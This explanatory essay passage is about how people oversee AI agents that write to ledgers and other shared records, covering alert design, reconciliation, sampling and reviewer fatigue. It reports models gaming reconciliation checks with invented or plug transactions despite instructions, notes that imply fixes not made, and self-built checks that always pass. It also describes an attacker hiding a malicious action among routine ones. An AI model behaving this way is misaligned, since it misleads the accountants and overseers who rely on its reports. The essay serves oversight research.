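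Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The result also depends on the guard sorting better than chance. Under the same formula, if the guard chose at random which actions to hold back, sending one more would always help a little, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding more at the end of the queue would not make the earlier reviews worse. A coding agent usually needs an answer at once, but a firm can hold a day's invoices and sort them by risk before anyone reviews them.

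An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with only 50 routine actions as cover. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 routine actions as cover, but by 250 the reviewer was as fatigued as under the stricter guard.

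Turan limits the argument to judgements with no objective answer and excludes cases such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out. Reviewing a ledger involves both kinds of judgement, and the reviewer gets tired making either. For example, a bank statement can settle whether the firm paid 1,240 dollars, but two good accountants may disagree about whether a 900-dollar printer is equipment.

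### How people approve in practice

Anthropic has since measured this decline in human reviewers, in a study published in August 2026. The study had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer also loses most of its initial catch rate by about the 65th review, but it starts from 100%. Judging by these figures, the simulation greatly overestimates how much a fresh reviewer catches, which Turan acknowledges by calling its danger figures lower bounds.

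The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An accountant who will have to explain the books to the tax office has more reason to read before approving. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a laptop recorded under office supplies is not obviously a mistake.

Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have added almost nothing in this test. This is strong evidence about blatant commands of the kind the classifier was designed to stop, but it does not apply to accounting entries, where the classifier would need to know the firm's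 rules.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. Some of this gap exists because a plan leaves more room for differences of taste than a single command does. The gap still suggests that a bookkeeping agent should ask the accountant to approve its intended treatment once ("post laptops as office supplies") instead of asking for 30 separate approvals. The accountant is more likely to notice the mistake when it is stated as a rule than when approving invoices one at a time.

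Many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from start to stop) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

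Letting an agent work and interrupting it when necessary is a reasonable way to supervise one that writes code, because somebody can test the code before release. It suits a shared record less well, because by the time the overseer interrupts, the entry is already in the record and others may have acted on it. Anthropic expects the shift to this kind of supervision to be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

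### Three ways to raise an alert

When an agent's changes go into the record without approval, an alert can still point a person to the doubtful ones. The simplest alerts use a fixed rule, such as flagging any office supplies entry over 1,000 dollars. This rule catches a 1,200-dollar laptop entered as office supplies but misses one that costs 900. Everyone can understand why the alert appeared, but the rule catches only the kinds of mistakes that somebody foresaw.

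An anomaly score measures how far a write departs from the usual pattern. Suppose a supplier's invoices average 1,240 dollars with a standard deviation of 80. A new invoice for 1,640 dollars is five standard deviations above the average, so it is worth checking even though nobody wrote a rule about that supplier. The method fails when a mistake has been repeated until it is the usual pattern. If the agent has already posted twenty laptops to office supplies, the twenty-first gets a low anomaly score, while the first laptop posted to the correct account gets a high one.

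The third possible signal is the agent's confidence. The model attaches a number to its choice of account, and the software raises an alert if the number is below, say, 70%. This works only if the numbers match the agent's accuracy, so that entries with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. An agent that has misunderstood the firm's rule will be confident and wrong every time. Some agents also stop and ask when they are unsure. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

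### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is the share of writes that are wrong. When it is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose agents make 100,000 writes a day in a company's records, and 100 of those writes (0.1%) are wrong. A detector that catches 90% of the wrong writes and flags 2% of the 99,900 correct ones raises 90 real alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about 4% of its alerts are real.

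| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every bad change would hardly change the share of alerts that flag real problems, but cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% raises it to about 47%. At two minutes an alert, it also cuts the time spent reading alerts from 70 hours a day to a little over 6.

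In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong writes that the detector catches and *f* the share of correct writes that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The formula also implies that a detector can look better in a trial than in use if the trial set contains a higher share of wrong entries. If a vendor tests the first detector in the table on a set in which half the entries are wrong, 98% of its alerts will be real. A buyer therefore needs the false-flag rate on ordinary entries and an estimate of how many of the company's own entries are wrong.

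### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alert. The decision depends on two costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a wrong write, *F* the cost of a false alert, and *q* the probability that a write with a given score is wrong. Staying silent costs *qM* on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − *q*)*F*. An alert is therefore worthwhile when

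*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alert wastes 2 dollars of a reviewer's time and a missed error costs 200 dollars, an alert is worth showing when the chance that it is real is above 2/202, or about 1%. A detector whose alerts are real 4% of the time is therefore well worth having, even though its users will complain about it.

But the rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong write that an alert points to. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of them, an alert on a wrong write saves *rM* on average, and the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *rM*). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold rises from 1% to about 7%, and reading all of that detector's alerts would cost more than it saves. Each additional alert may also lower *r* for the others, which the formula leaves out. When *r* is low, the company should flag fewer writes or make the alerts easier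 to judge.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a classifier that flags agent actions in two stages. A quick check runs first, and a slower check then reviews whatever the first one flags. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Adding the second stage cut false flags to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

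Applied to the 100,000 writes above, the second stage would remove about 8,100 false alerts a day and let about 10 more errors through. That is worthwhile unless a missed error does more harm than about 780 false alerts, as a wrong dose in a patient's file would but a wrong address probably wouldn't. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real cases, and they come from coding. The operators of ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, instead start by choosing what share of good edits they are willing to let it revert by mistake.

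Turan's guard had to send almost everything to a person, partly because a missed action from the "block" group was counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Two thirds of the actions were also dangerous. In a ledger where one entry in a thousand is wrong, the same weighting would justify far fewer alerts.

### How accountants respond to low confidence

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT have studied what accountants do when their software gives a suggestion a low confidence score. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. The firms' software, from a company that worked with the researchers, suggests an account for each transaction and gives each suggestion a confidence score.

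Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the AI's confidence score was low, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, an article from Stanford. The researchers are more cautious in a passage quoted by CFO Dive, which says less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low" or may use its suggestions too little. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions, so experience only reduced the problem.

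A low-confidence alert is therefore more useful to a senior accountant than to a trainee. Most firms show these alerts to junior staff, who do the routine coding of transactions. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that senior staff in the study used AI selectively, more than others for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which take more judgement.

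These findings don't show that experience causes better oversight, because senior accountants may also have different clients, more time for each entry, or the authority to overrule a suggestion without asking anyone. The study's headline results may not be caused by AI either. Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, but well-organised firms may be both quicker to adopt AI and quicker to close their books. The AI users also spread transactions over 12% more accounts, which the researchers count as better reporting. More accounts make a ledger more detailed, but a transaction can still be recorded in the wrong one.

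In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the registration of a planned experiment, Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms in their data chose to use AI, and propose assigning it to accountants at random instead. In a pilot, the participants who received AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately. The pilot is better evidence that the software helps, but it cannot explain the difference between senior and junior staff, because researchers cannot assign experience at random. An experiment could, however, vary the confidence score shown for the same transaction to test whether senior and junior staff react differently.

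### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest record of how people respond to alerts. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, the record system shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. A person reviewing an AI agent's changes is in much the same position, although the hospital alerts concern orders made by people.

Clinicians override most such warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Such figures depend on the accuracy of the hospital's alert log. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, compared 65 logged alerts at a Canadian hospital with the patients' charts. Of these, 57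 matched, and for all 57 the log also recorded the override correctly.

A high override rate does not show that doctors ignore good advice. If only 13% of alerts matter, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 87% of them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. To learn whether doctors are using judgement or overriding alerts out of habit, a hospital has to check whether each override in a sample was right.

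Clinicians override narrower alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that appear only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 warnings (37%). The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

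The same data suggest that many of these overrides were deliberate. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, but only 4% in the remaining cases (calculated by subtraction). They seem to have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could have it again. People who click without reading would not produce such a difference, though it does not show that the clinicians were right.

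There is also some evidence of fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another review, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who saw more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who saw fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time, and busier wards may differ in other ways, so it cannot show that the alerts were the cause.

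Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that was meant for staff admitting a patient but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Fixing or removing such alerts does not reduce safety. To cut alerts further, a hospital has to give up some safety. The review of shared decision support describes a medical centre with 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre redesigned the system, alerts fell by 75% and staff accepted more of those that remained. Acceptance is easy to count, but the centre would also need to know how many harmful orders the removed alerts would have stopped.

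## Audits after the fact: reconciliation and sampling

An error that raises no alert is already in the ledger when the month ends. The firm's accountant can then look for it through reconciliation, which compares the ledger with independent evidence of the same facts, or through sampling, which checks a sample of entries against their source documents.

### A worked bank reconciliation

The most familiar reconciliation compares the firm's cash account with its bank statement. *Accounting reconciliation 101*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists the steps in order: gather both records, match them line by line, list the mismatches, investigate and adjust, confirm that the balances agree, and sign off. Suppose September looked like this (invented figures, in dollars).

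| Date | Item | Agent's cash account | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sept | Opening balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 Sept | Customer's payment | +2,400 | +2,400 |
| 8 Sept | Laptop | −1,200 | −1,200 |
| 12 Sept | Printer repair | −540 | −450 |
| 15 Sept | Rent | −1,500 | −1,500 |
| 19 Sept | Courier | −85 | −85 |
| 20 Sept | Courier | −85 | No entry |
| 28 Sept | Cheque to a supplier | −600 | No entry |
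| 30 Sept | Bank fee | No entry | −25 |
| 30 Sept | Closing balance | 8,390 | 9,140 |

The balances differ by 750 dollars, and four lines do not match. The accountant traces each one to a document. The repair invoice is for 450 dollars, so the agent swapped two digits and deducted 90 dollars too much. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so accountants look out for such differences. The courier sent only one invoice, so the entry of 20 September is a duplicate. The supplier has not yet paid in the cheque, so that mismatch needs no correction. The agent never recorded the bank's fee.

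Together these explain the whole gap: 90 + 85 + 600 − 25 = 750. Once the accountant corrects the three errors, the cash account balance is 8,540 dollars, which equals the bank's 9,140 less the outstanding cheque.

Comparing only the closing balances is quicker but much less reliable, because errors can cancel out. If the bank had also paid a 750-dollar bill that the agent never recorded, both balances would be 8,390 dollars even though five lines did not match.

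Reconciling the books against bank statements can miss errors and fraud. If an agent records the purchase of a 1,200-dollar laptop, the cash entry matches the statement whether the other half of the entry is under equipment or office supplies. A payment to a fraudster who has changed a supplier's bank details also matches, because the money did leave the account. Reconciliation also won't reveal a bill that the agent failed to record until somebody pays it.

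Other evidence can fill some of these gaps. A supplier's list of unpaid invoices reveals the missing bill, and comparing the equipment account with a count of the laptops in the office reveals the missing laptop. But the evidence has to be independent of the record. If a hospital compares the patient's file with the pharmacy's list of drugs dispensed, the wrong dose of 50 milligrams will match, because the pharmacist took it from the file.

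Miscategorized transactions may well be among the most common errors that a bank reconciliation misses. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports a test in which none of 19 general-purpose models exceeded 70% accuracy at classifying 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. Digits, which ran the test, sells a competing system and reported a higher score for it.

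### AccountingBench: balanced books with unjustified entries

In July 2025 Penrose, which sells accounting software, published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed a company's books month by month. The models worked from a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose judged their results against a certified public accountant's work on the same books.

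Members of the Penrose team described the set-up in an online discussion (frontpage holds a copy). Each model received the company's list of accounts, eight months of earlier entries to use as precedents, and the new transactions. It could query the data, run Python code and build further tools. The team cleared the model's working memory every month but let it look up its past decisions and comments. The model also had to reconcile the ledger with the account statements and identify the transactions that caused any difference.

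Public Accountant quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Penrose's team put Claude and Grok 4 within the range of human accountants for the first few months. Later, balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. Lee notes in *AI In Accounting* that some models could not close even one month. Penrose ran each model three times and charted only the run with the highest final accuracy, so the other runs were no more accurate at the end.

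The errors compounded. By the later months, a model's opening bank balance might differ from the statement's by over $100,000. The model then tended to do nothing, or to make one rough pass without removing duplicates, which made the next month even harder.

Yet the models kept passing the reconciliation checks. Some invented transactions, and some pulled in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One model's log, quoted in the discussion, includes the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The team had told the models not to game the checks. This reduced the behaviour at first, but the models eventually ignored the instruction. Human bookkeepers do this too, and accountants call the result a plug entry. For an overseer, the models that gave up did less harm, because an unfinished month is much easier to notice than an invented transaction.

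Lee adds that the models had trouble with accruals, deferred revenue and depreciation, and defaulted to recording cash when it moved. For example, if a customer pays for a year's subscription in January, only a twelfth of the payment is January's income. A model that records all of it in January gets the profit wrong for every month of the year, even though its cash account matches the bank statement exactly.

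An agent that can see a check may try to pass it rather than keep the records accurate. The firm can reduce this risk by getting the statement directly from the bank and running the comparison on a system the agent can't access. It can also reject any entry that lacks a source document, and have the accountant read every entry the agent made to close a gap. There should be few of these entries, and they would include any plug, a made-up amount entered to make the balances match.

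### What happens when a model sees the check

Hiding a check has a drawback, because an agent that never sees the result cannot use it to correct honest mistakes. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *FinBalance*. They gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses and asked for journal entries and a final balance sheet. A program then recomputed the balance sheet from the model's entries and showed the model how far each section of its reported balance sheet was off from the recomputed one. The model could then revise once.

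The feedback raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. But in 23 of the 143 bundles, the documents contradicted each other, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, smaller models correctly identified the contradiction in 3 to 12 fewer of these bundles, a drop of 13 to 52 percentage points. The feedback probably pushed the models to make the figures agree even when the documents contradicted each other.

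In this test, the balance sheet was right 47% of the time when the program added up DeepSeek Chat's entries, but only 7% of the time when the model reported it itself. An overseer should therefore let ordinary software compute the totals. Of the Gemini 3 Flash entries with the correct accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. An accountant who follows such a citation will open the wrong document and may change accounts or amounts that were already correct.

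### Newer results

Newer models have superseded those tested in AccountingBench, so its exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a close recent equivalent. The company Mercor built it with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. The test has 160 tasks, including 61 reconciliations, at ten simulated companies. Experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task.

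Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports results for nine models that attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, or more than 2.6% fully right on all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model got a fully right result on any attempt.

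These tasks are separate, so the test cannot show whether today's models would still drift over a year. An answer that misses one criterion out of fourteen also counts as incomplete, so the full-marks figures may be harsher than a client's judgment. The pattern of failure is more useful to an auditor. Most failures of the three best models were reasoning errors, and Mercor describes a model that finds a discrepancy early on and then leaves it out of the final journal entry. The agent's notes would suggest that it had dealt with the problem.

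### Errors that arithmetic checks miss

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, studied why agents get financial work wrong. Their test, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a spreadsheet from scratch. They tested recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the most accurate agent got every answer right in 59% of cases. They sorted all the wrong attempts by cause.

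| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Wrongly built model | 11% | Recorded a tax payment as money coming in |
| No sense check | 2% | Let a share of customers grow past 100% |

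Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failures among the Claude and GPT agents, and 52% among the other agents. Better models make far fewer mistakes in building and delivering the spreadsheet, so most of their remaining errors are the kinds that are hardest to detect automatically.

If an agent doubles the payroll and then adds up the doubled figures correctly, debits still equal credits and every total agrees. If it also makes the payments, the bank statement shows the doubled amounts too. The error appears only when someone compares a payment with the employment contract. Formulas also cannot detect that a figure answers the wrong question. In another task, seven agents reported a company's share capital (933.6 million) when the question asked how much it had changed (26.4 million).

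Checks that the agents built themselves often didn't help. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast fell between the lowest and highest values from those years, a test that an average always passes. In dozens of workbooks, the main status cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it were broken.

Building a spreadsheet from scratch differs from posting invoices, so the percentages may not apply to a ledger. But recording the laptop under office supplies is the same type of error. The agent did the arithmetic correctly but either missed the firm's rule or misjudged what the rule covers.

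### How many entries to sample

Somebody therefore has to check individual entries against the invoice, contract or rule they depend on. Nobody will do that for all 4,000 entries a month, so the accountant checks a random sample, using a short calculation to set its size.

Let *r* be the share of entries that are wrong. A randomly chosen entry is correct with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* such entries are all correct with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong entry is therefore

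1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

For a random sample of *n* entries to have at least a 95% chance of including a wrong one, (1 − *r*)^*n* must be at most 0.05, where *r* is the share of all entries that are wrong. The accountant therefore needs to sample at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) entries, which is 598 when *r* = 0.5%.

Reviewers also miss some of the errors in the entries they check. If a reviewer recognises a share *d* of the wrong entries, *rd* replaces *r* in the formula. At *d* = 60%, the effective rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, and the required sample grows to 998.

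| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance, perfect reviewer | Sample for a 95% chance, reviewer who recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

For low error rates, dividing 3 by *rd* gives nearly the same answer. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary when the sample is a large part of the ledger, because the accountant does not draw the same entry twice. If 20 of 4,000 entries are wrong, a perfect reviewer would need to check only about 560. At two minutes an entry, 598 entries take 20 hours and 998 take 33.

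Records can still contain errors when an audit sample has none. If a perfect reviewer reads 598 entries and finds no errors, the accountant can say that an error rate of 0.5% or more would produce that result at most one time in twenty. The rate could still be 0.2%, which would mean eight wrong entries in the month.

Sampling does not clean up the ledger by itself. If 20 of 4,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 598 will contain about three of them, and correcting those leaves about 17 in the ledger. The accountant has to work out why the three are wrong and then search the audit trail for other errors with the same cause. Random checks may also make overseers more careful.

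### Random, risk-weighted and stratified samples

Errors are usually more common in some kinds of entries than in others. Suppose 3,600 of the month's entries are routine, and 4 of them are wrong. The other 400 are unusual (new suppliers, manual adjustments, large amounts), and 16 of them are wrong. The accountant has time to read 300 entries.

| Method | Routine entries read | Unusual entries read | Routine errors expected in the sample | Unusual errors expected in the sample |
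|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 270 | About 30 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Risk-weighted (all from the unusual group) | 0 | 300 | 0 | 12 |
| Stratified (half from each group) | 150 | 150 | 0.2 | 6 |

Risk-weighted sampling gives suspicious entries a greater chance of selection. The table shows the extreme case, in which the accountant reads only suspicious entries. This finds the most errors for the time spent if the accountant has guessed correctly where they are, but it reveals nothing about the routine entries, where the 40-cent tax errors are. A purely random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but wastes much of the reading on routine entries.

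Stratified sampling divides the ledger into groups and draws randomly within each. The accountant can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its size. A plain average of the 300 results would overstate the rate, because half of them come from a group that makes up a tenth of the ledger. Stratified sampling is usually the best of these methods for an agent's ledger, since it can also find types of error nobody expected.

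Auditors of American public companies already select entries by risk. *AuditCopilot* (Thrift, 2026) explains that the auditing standard AS 2401 requires them to test journal entries, and gives typical warning signs, such as an entry posted after midnight or for a round amount. The fraud at Satyam Computer Services, an Indian company, shows why round amounts are worth checking. In 2006 managers there created a set of 27 false invoices, all for multiples of 5,000 dollars and nine for multiples of 100,000 dollars, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

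These signs describe people who commit fraud, and some don't work for an agent. A bookkeeping agent may post half its entries at night, so the midnight rule would flag thousands of legitimate ones. More useful signs for an agent include an adjustment with no source document, an account it has never used, an amount just under its approval limit, and the first entries after a software update. The small firm in the example is not a public company, so AS 2401 does not bind its accountant, who can still easily use the same method.

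### Errors that come in clusters

Agents' errors tend to come in groups, like the laptops posted to office supplies or the few bad rounds in Laban and colleagues' editing test. This clustering doesn't affect the formula if the accountant draws single entries at random from the whole month, but it matters a great deal if the accountant reads whole batches.

Suppose all 20 wrong entries fall on one of the month's 20 working days, when a faulty version of the agent was running. A random sample of 598 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading every entry from three randomly chosen days takes about the same effort, since the agent makes 200 writes a day, but has only a 15% chance of including the faulty day.

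The adjustment for imperfect reviewers is even less reliable, because multiplying *r* by 60% assumes that the reviewer misses errors independently. If the errors all involve laptops and the reviewer does not know the firm's rule on laptops, the reviewer will pass every one. If there is a 40% chance of this, the chance of detection cannot exceed 60%, even if the sample grows from 998 entries to all 4,000. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more than a larger sample.

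Because errors cluster in time, an audit result also stays valid for only a limited period. A clean sample from September is weak evidence about October if the agent moved to a new model on October 1, even a supposedly better one. In *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026), the accounting software company DualEntry reports that, on its own test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% and the newer Opus 5 scored 72.3%. The gap is eight questions out of 101, which may be partly due to chance, but it gives no reason to skip a fresh sample after an update. The accountant can use the version number in the audit trail to treat each version's entries as a separate group.

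## Why human reviewers miss wrong entries

The accountant's sample size of 998 entries was based on a reviewer recognising 60% of the wrong ones. In a recent experiment with an AI coding agent, reviewers found and fixed only 39% of the errors that had passed the automatic checks. When they missed an error, they were usually confident that the work was correct.

### A coding agent whose errors passed the checks

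In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each oversee an agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it contained a silent error, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the requirements at any time.

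The tasks concerned a fitness club's records. Participants could not submit a task until the check passed, so they had to deal with the visible failures. They resolved 28 of the 71 silent errors that had a recorded outcome, and the catch rate varied greatly between tasks.

| What the agent's code did wrong | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one booking | 1 of 12 |
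| Dropped members from the second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Kept a machine's first status report instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Kept a member's first-listed waiting-list request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different class tags | 6 of 12 |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Participants' confidence hardly varied, with task averages between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the error or failed to fix it. A manager will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

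In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Where the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
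| Fixed the error after a targeted test | 26 |
| Fixed the error after reading the code | 2 |

In the refund task, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not necessarily reveal that the program ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible, but it would not test refunds. A charge of 50 dollars followed by a refund of 50 dollars could expose the error, because the balance should be zero and the faulty program would show 50. Even then, the participant had to realise that 50 was wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the error, so closer attention to the results on the screen would not have helped.

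Participants who resolved a silent error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who didn't spent 5.8 minutes. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judges its reviewers by clicks or entries per hour may discourage the behaviour that helps them find errors. Self-rated beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

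Some of this should carry over to shared records. Duplicates, dates and refunds are ordinary bookkeeping problems, and the laptop under office supplies also passes every automatic check. Accountants may have a harder job in one respect, because a programmer can run a program on an invented example, while an accountant has to compare an invoice with a document or rule that may not be at hand. Silent errors are also likely to be far rarer in a ledger than in the experiment, where they appeared in one task in three. But the participants were mostly intermediate programmers with an average age of 25, and at least one said that the tasks felt too unimportant to check carefully. An experienced accountant reviewing a client's books might do considerably better than 39%, so the figure isn't a suitable estimate for bookkeeping.

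### What a list of the agent's steps hides

To help their overseers, many agents list every step they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

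In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price. One knew because the agent had asked, and the other happened to be watching at that moment.

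The participants needed to know what the agent had failed to find and what it had assumed, but they saw a long, repetitive list of the steps it had taken. A bookkeeping agent's list, for example, might read "opened invoice, identified supplier, chose account, posted entry". Each step sounds sensible, but the list omits the agent's assumption that a laptop counts as office supplies.

The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's process, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. However, participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them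 little besides that process.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full list of steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click led to the relevant text and screenshot.

| Result | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when a participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
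| Average confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants judged 48 answers with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two answers. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display. The results are uncertain with only 12 participants, but they show no sign that the new display helped people catch more errors.

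The new display probably saved time because people could go straight to the evidence for a requirement instead of searching through the steps. Its green ticks may also explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out accuracy between the two displays. Few people would do that in everyday work.

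### What doctors found in AI-drafted notes

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, produced 7,545 notes with an AI tool that listens to consultations (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk if nobody corrected it).

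| Type of error | Drafts affected | Errors rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information that nobody had mentioned | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

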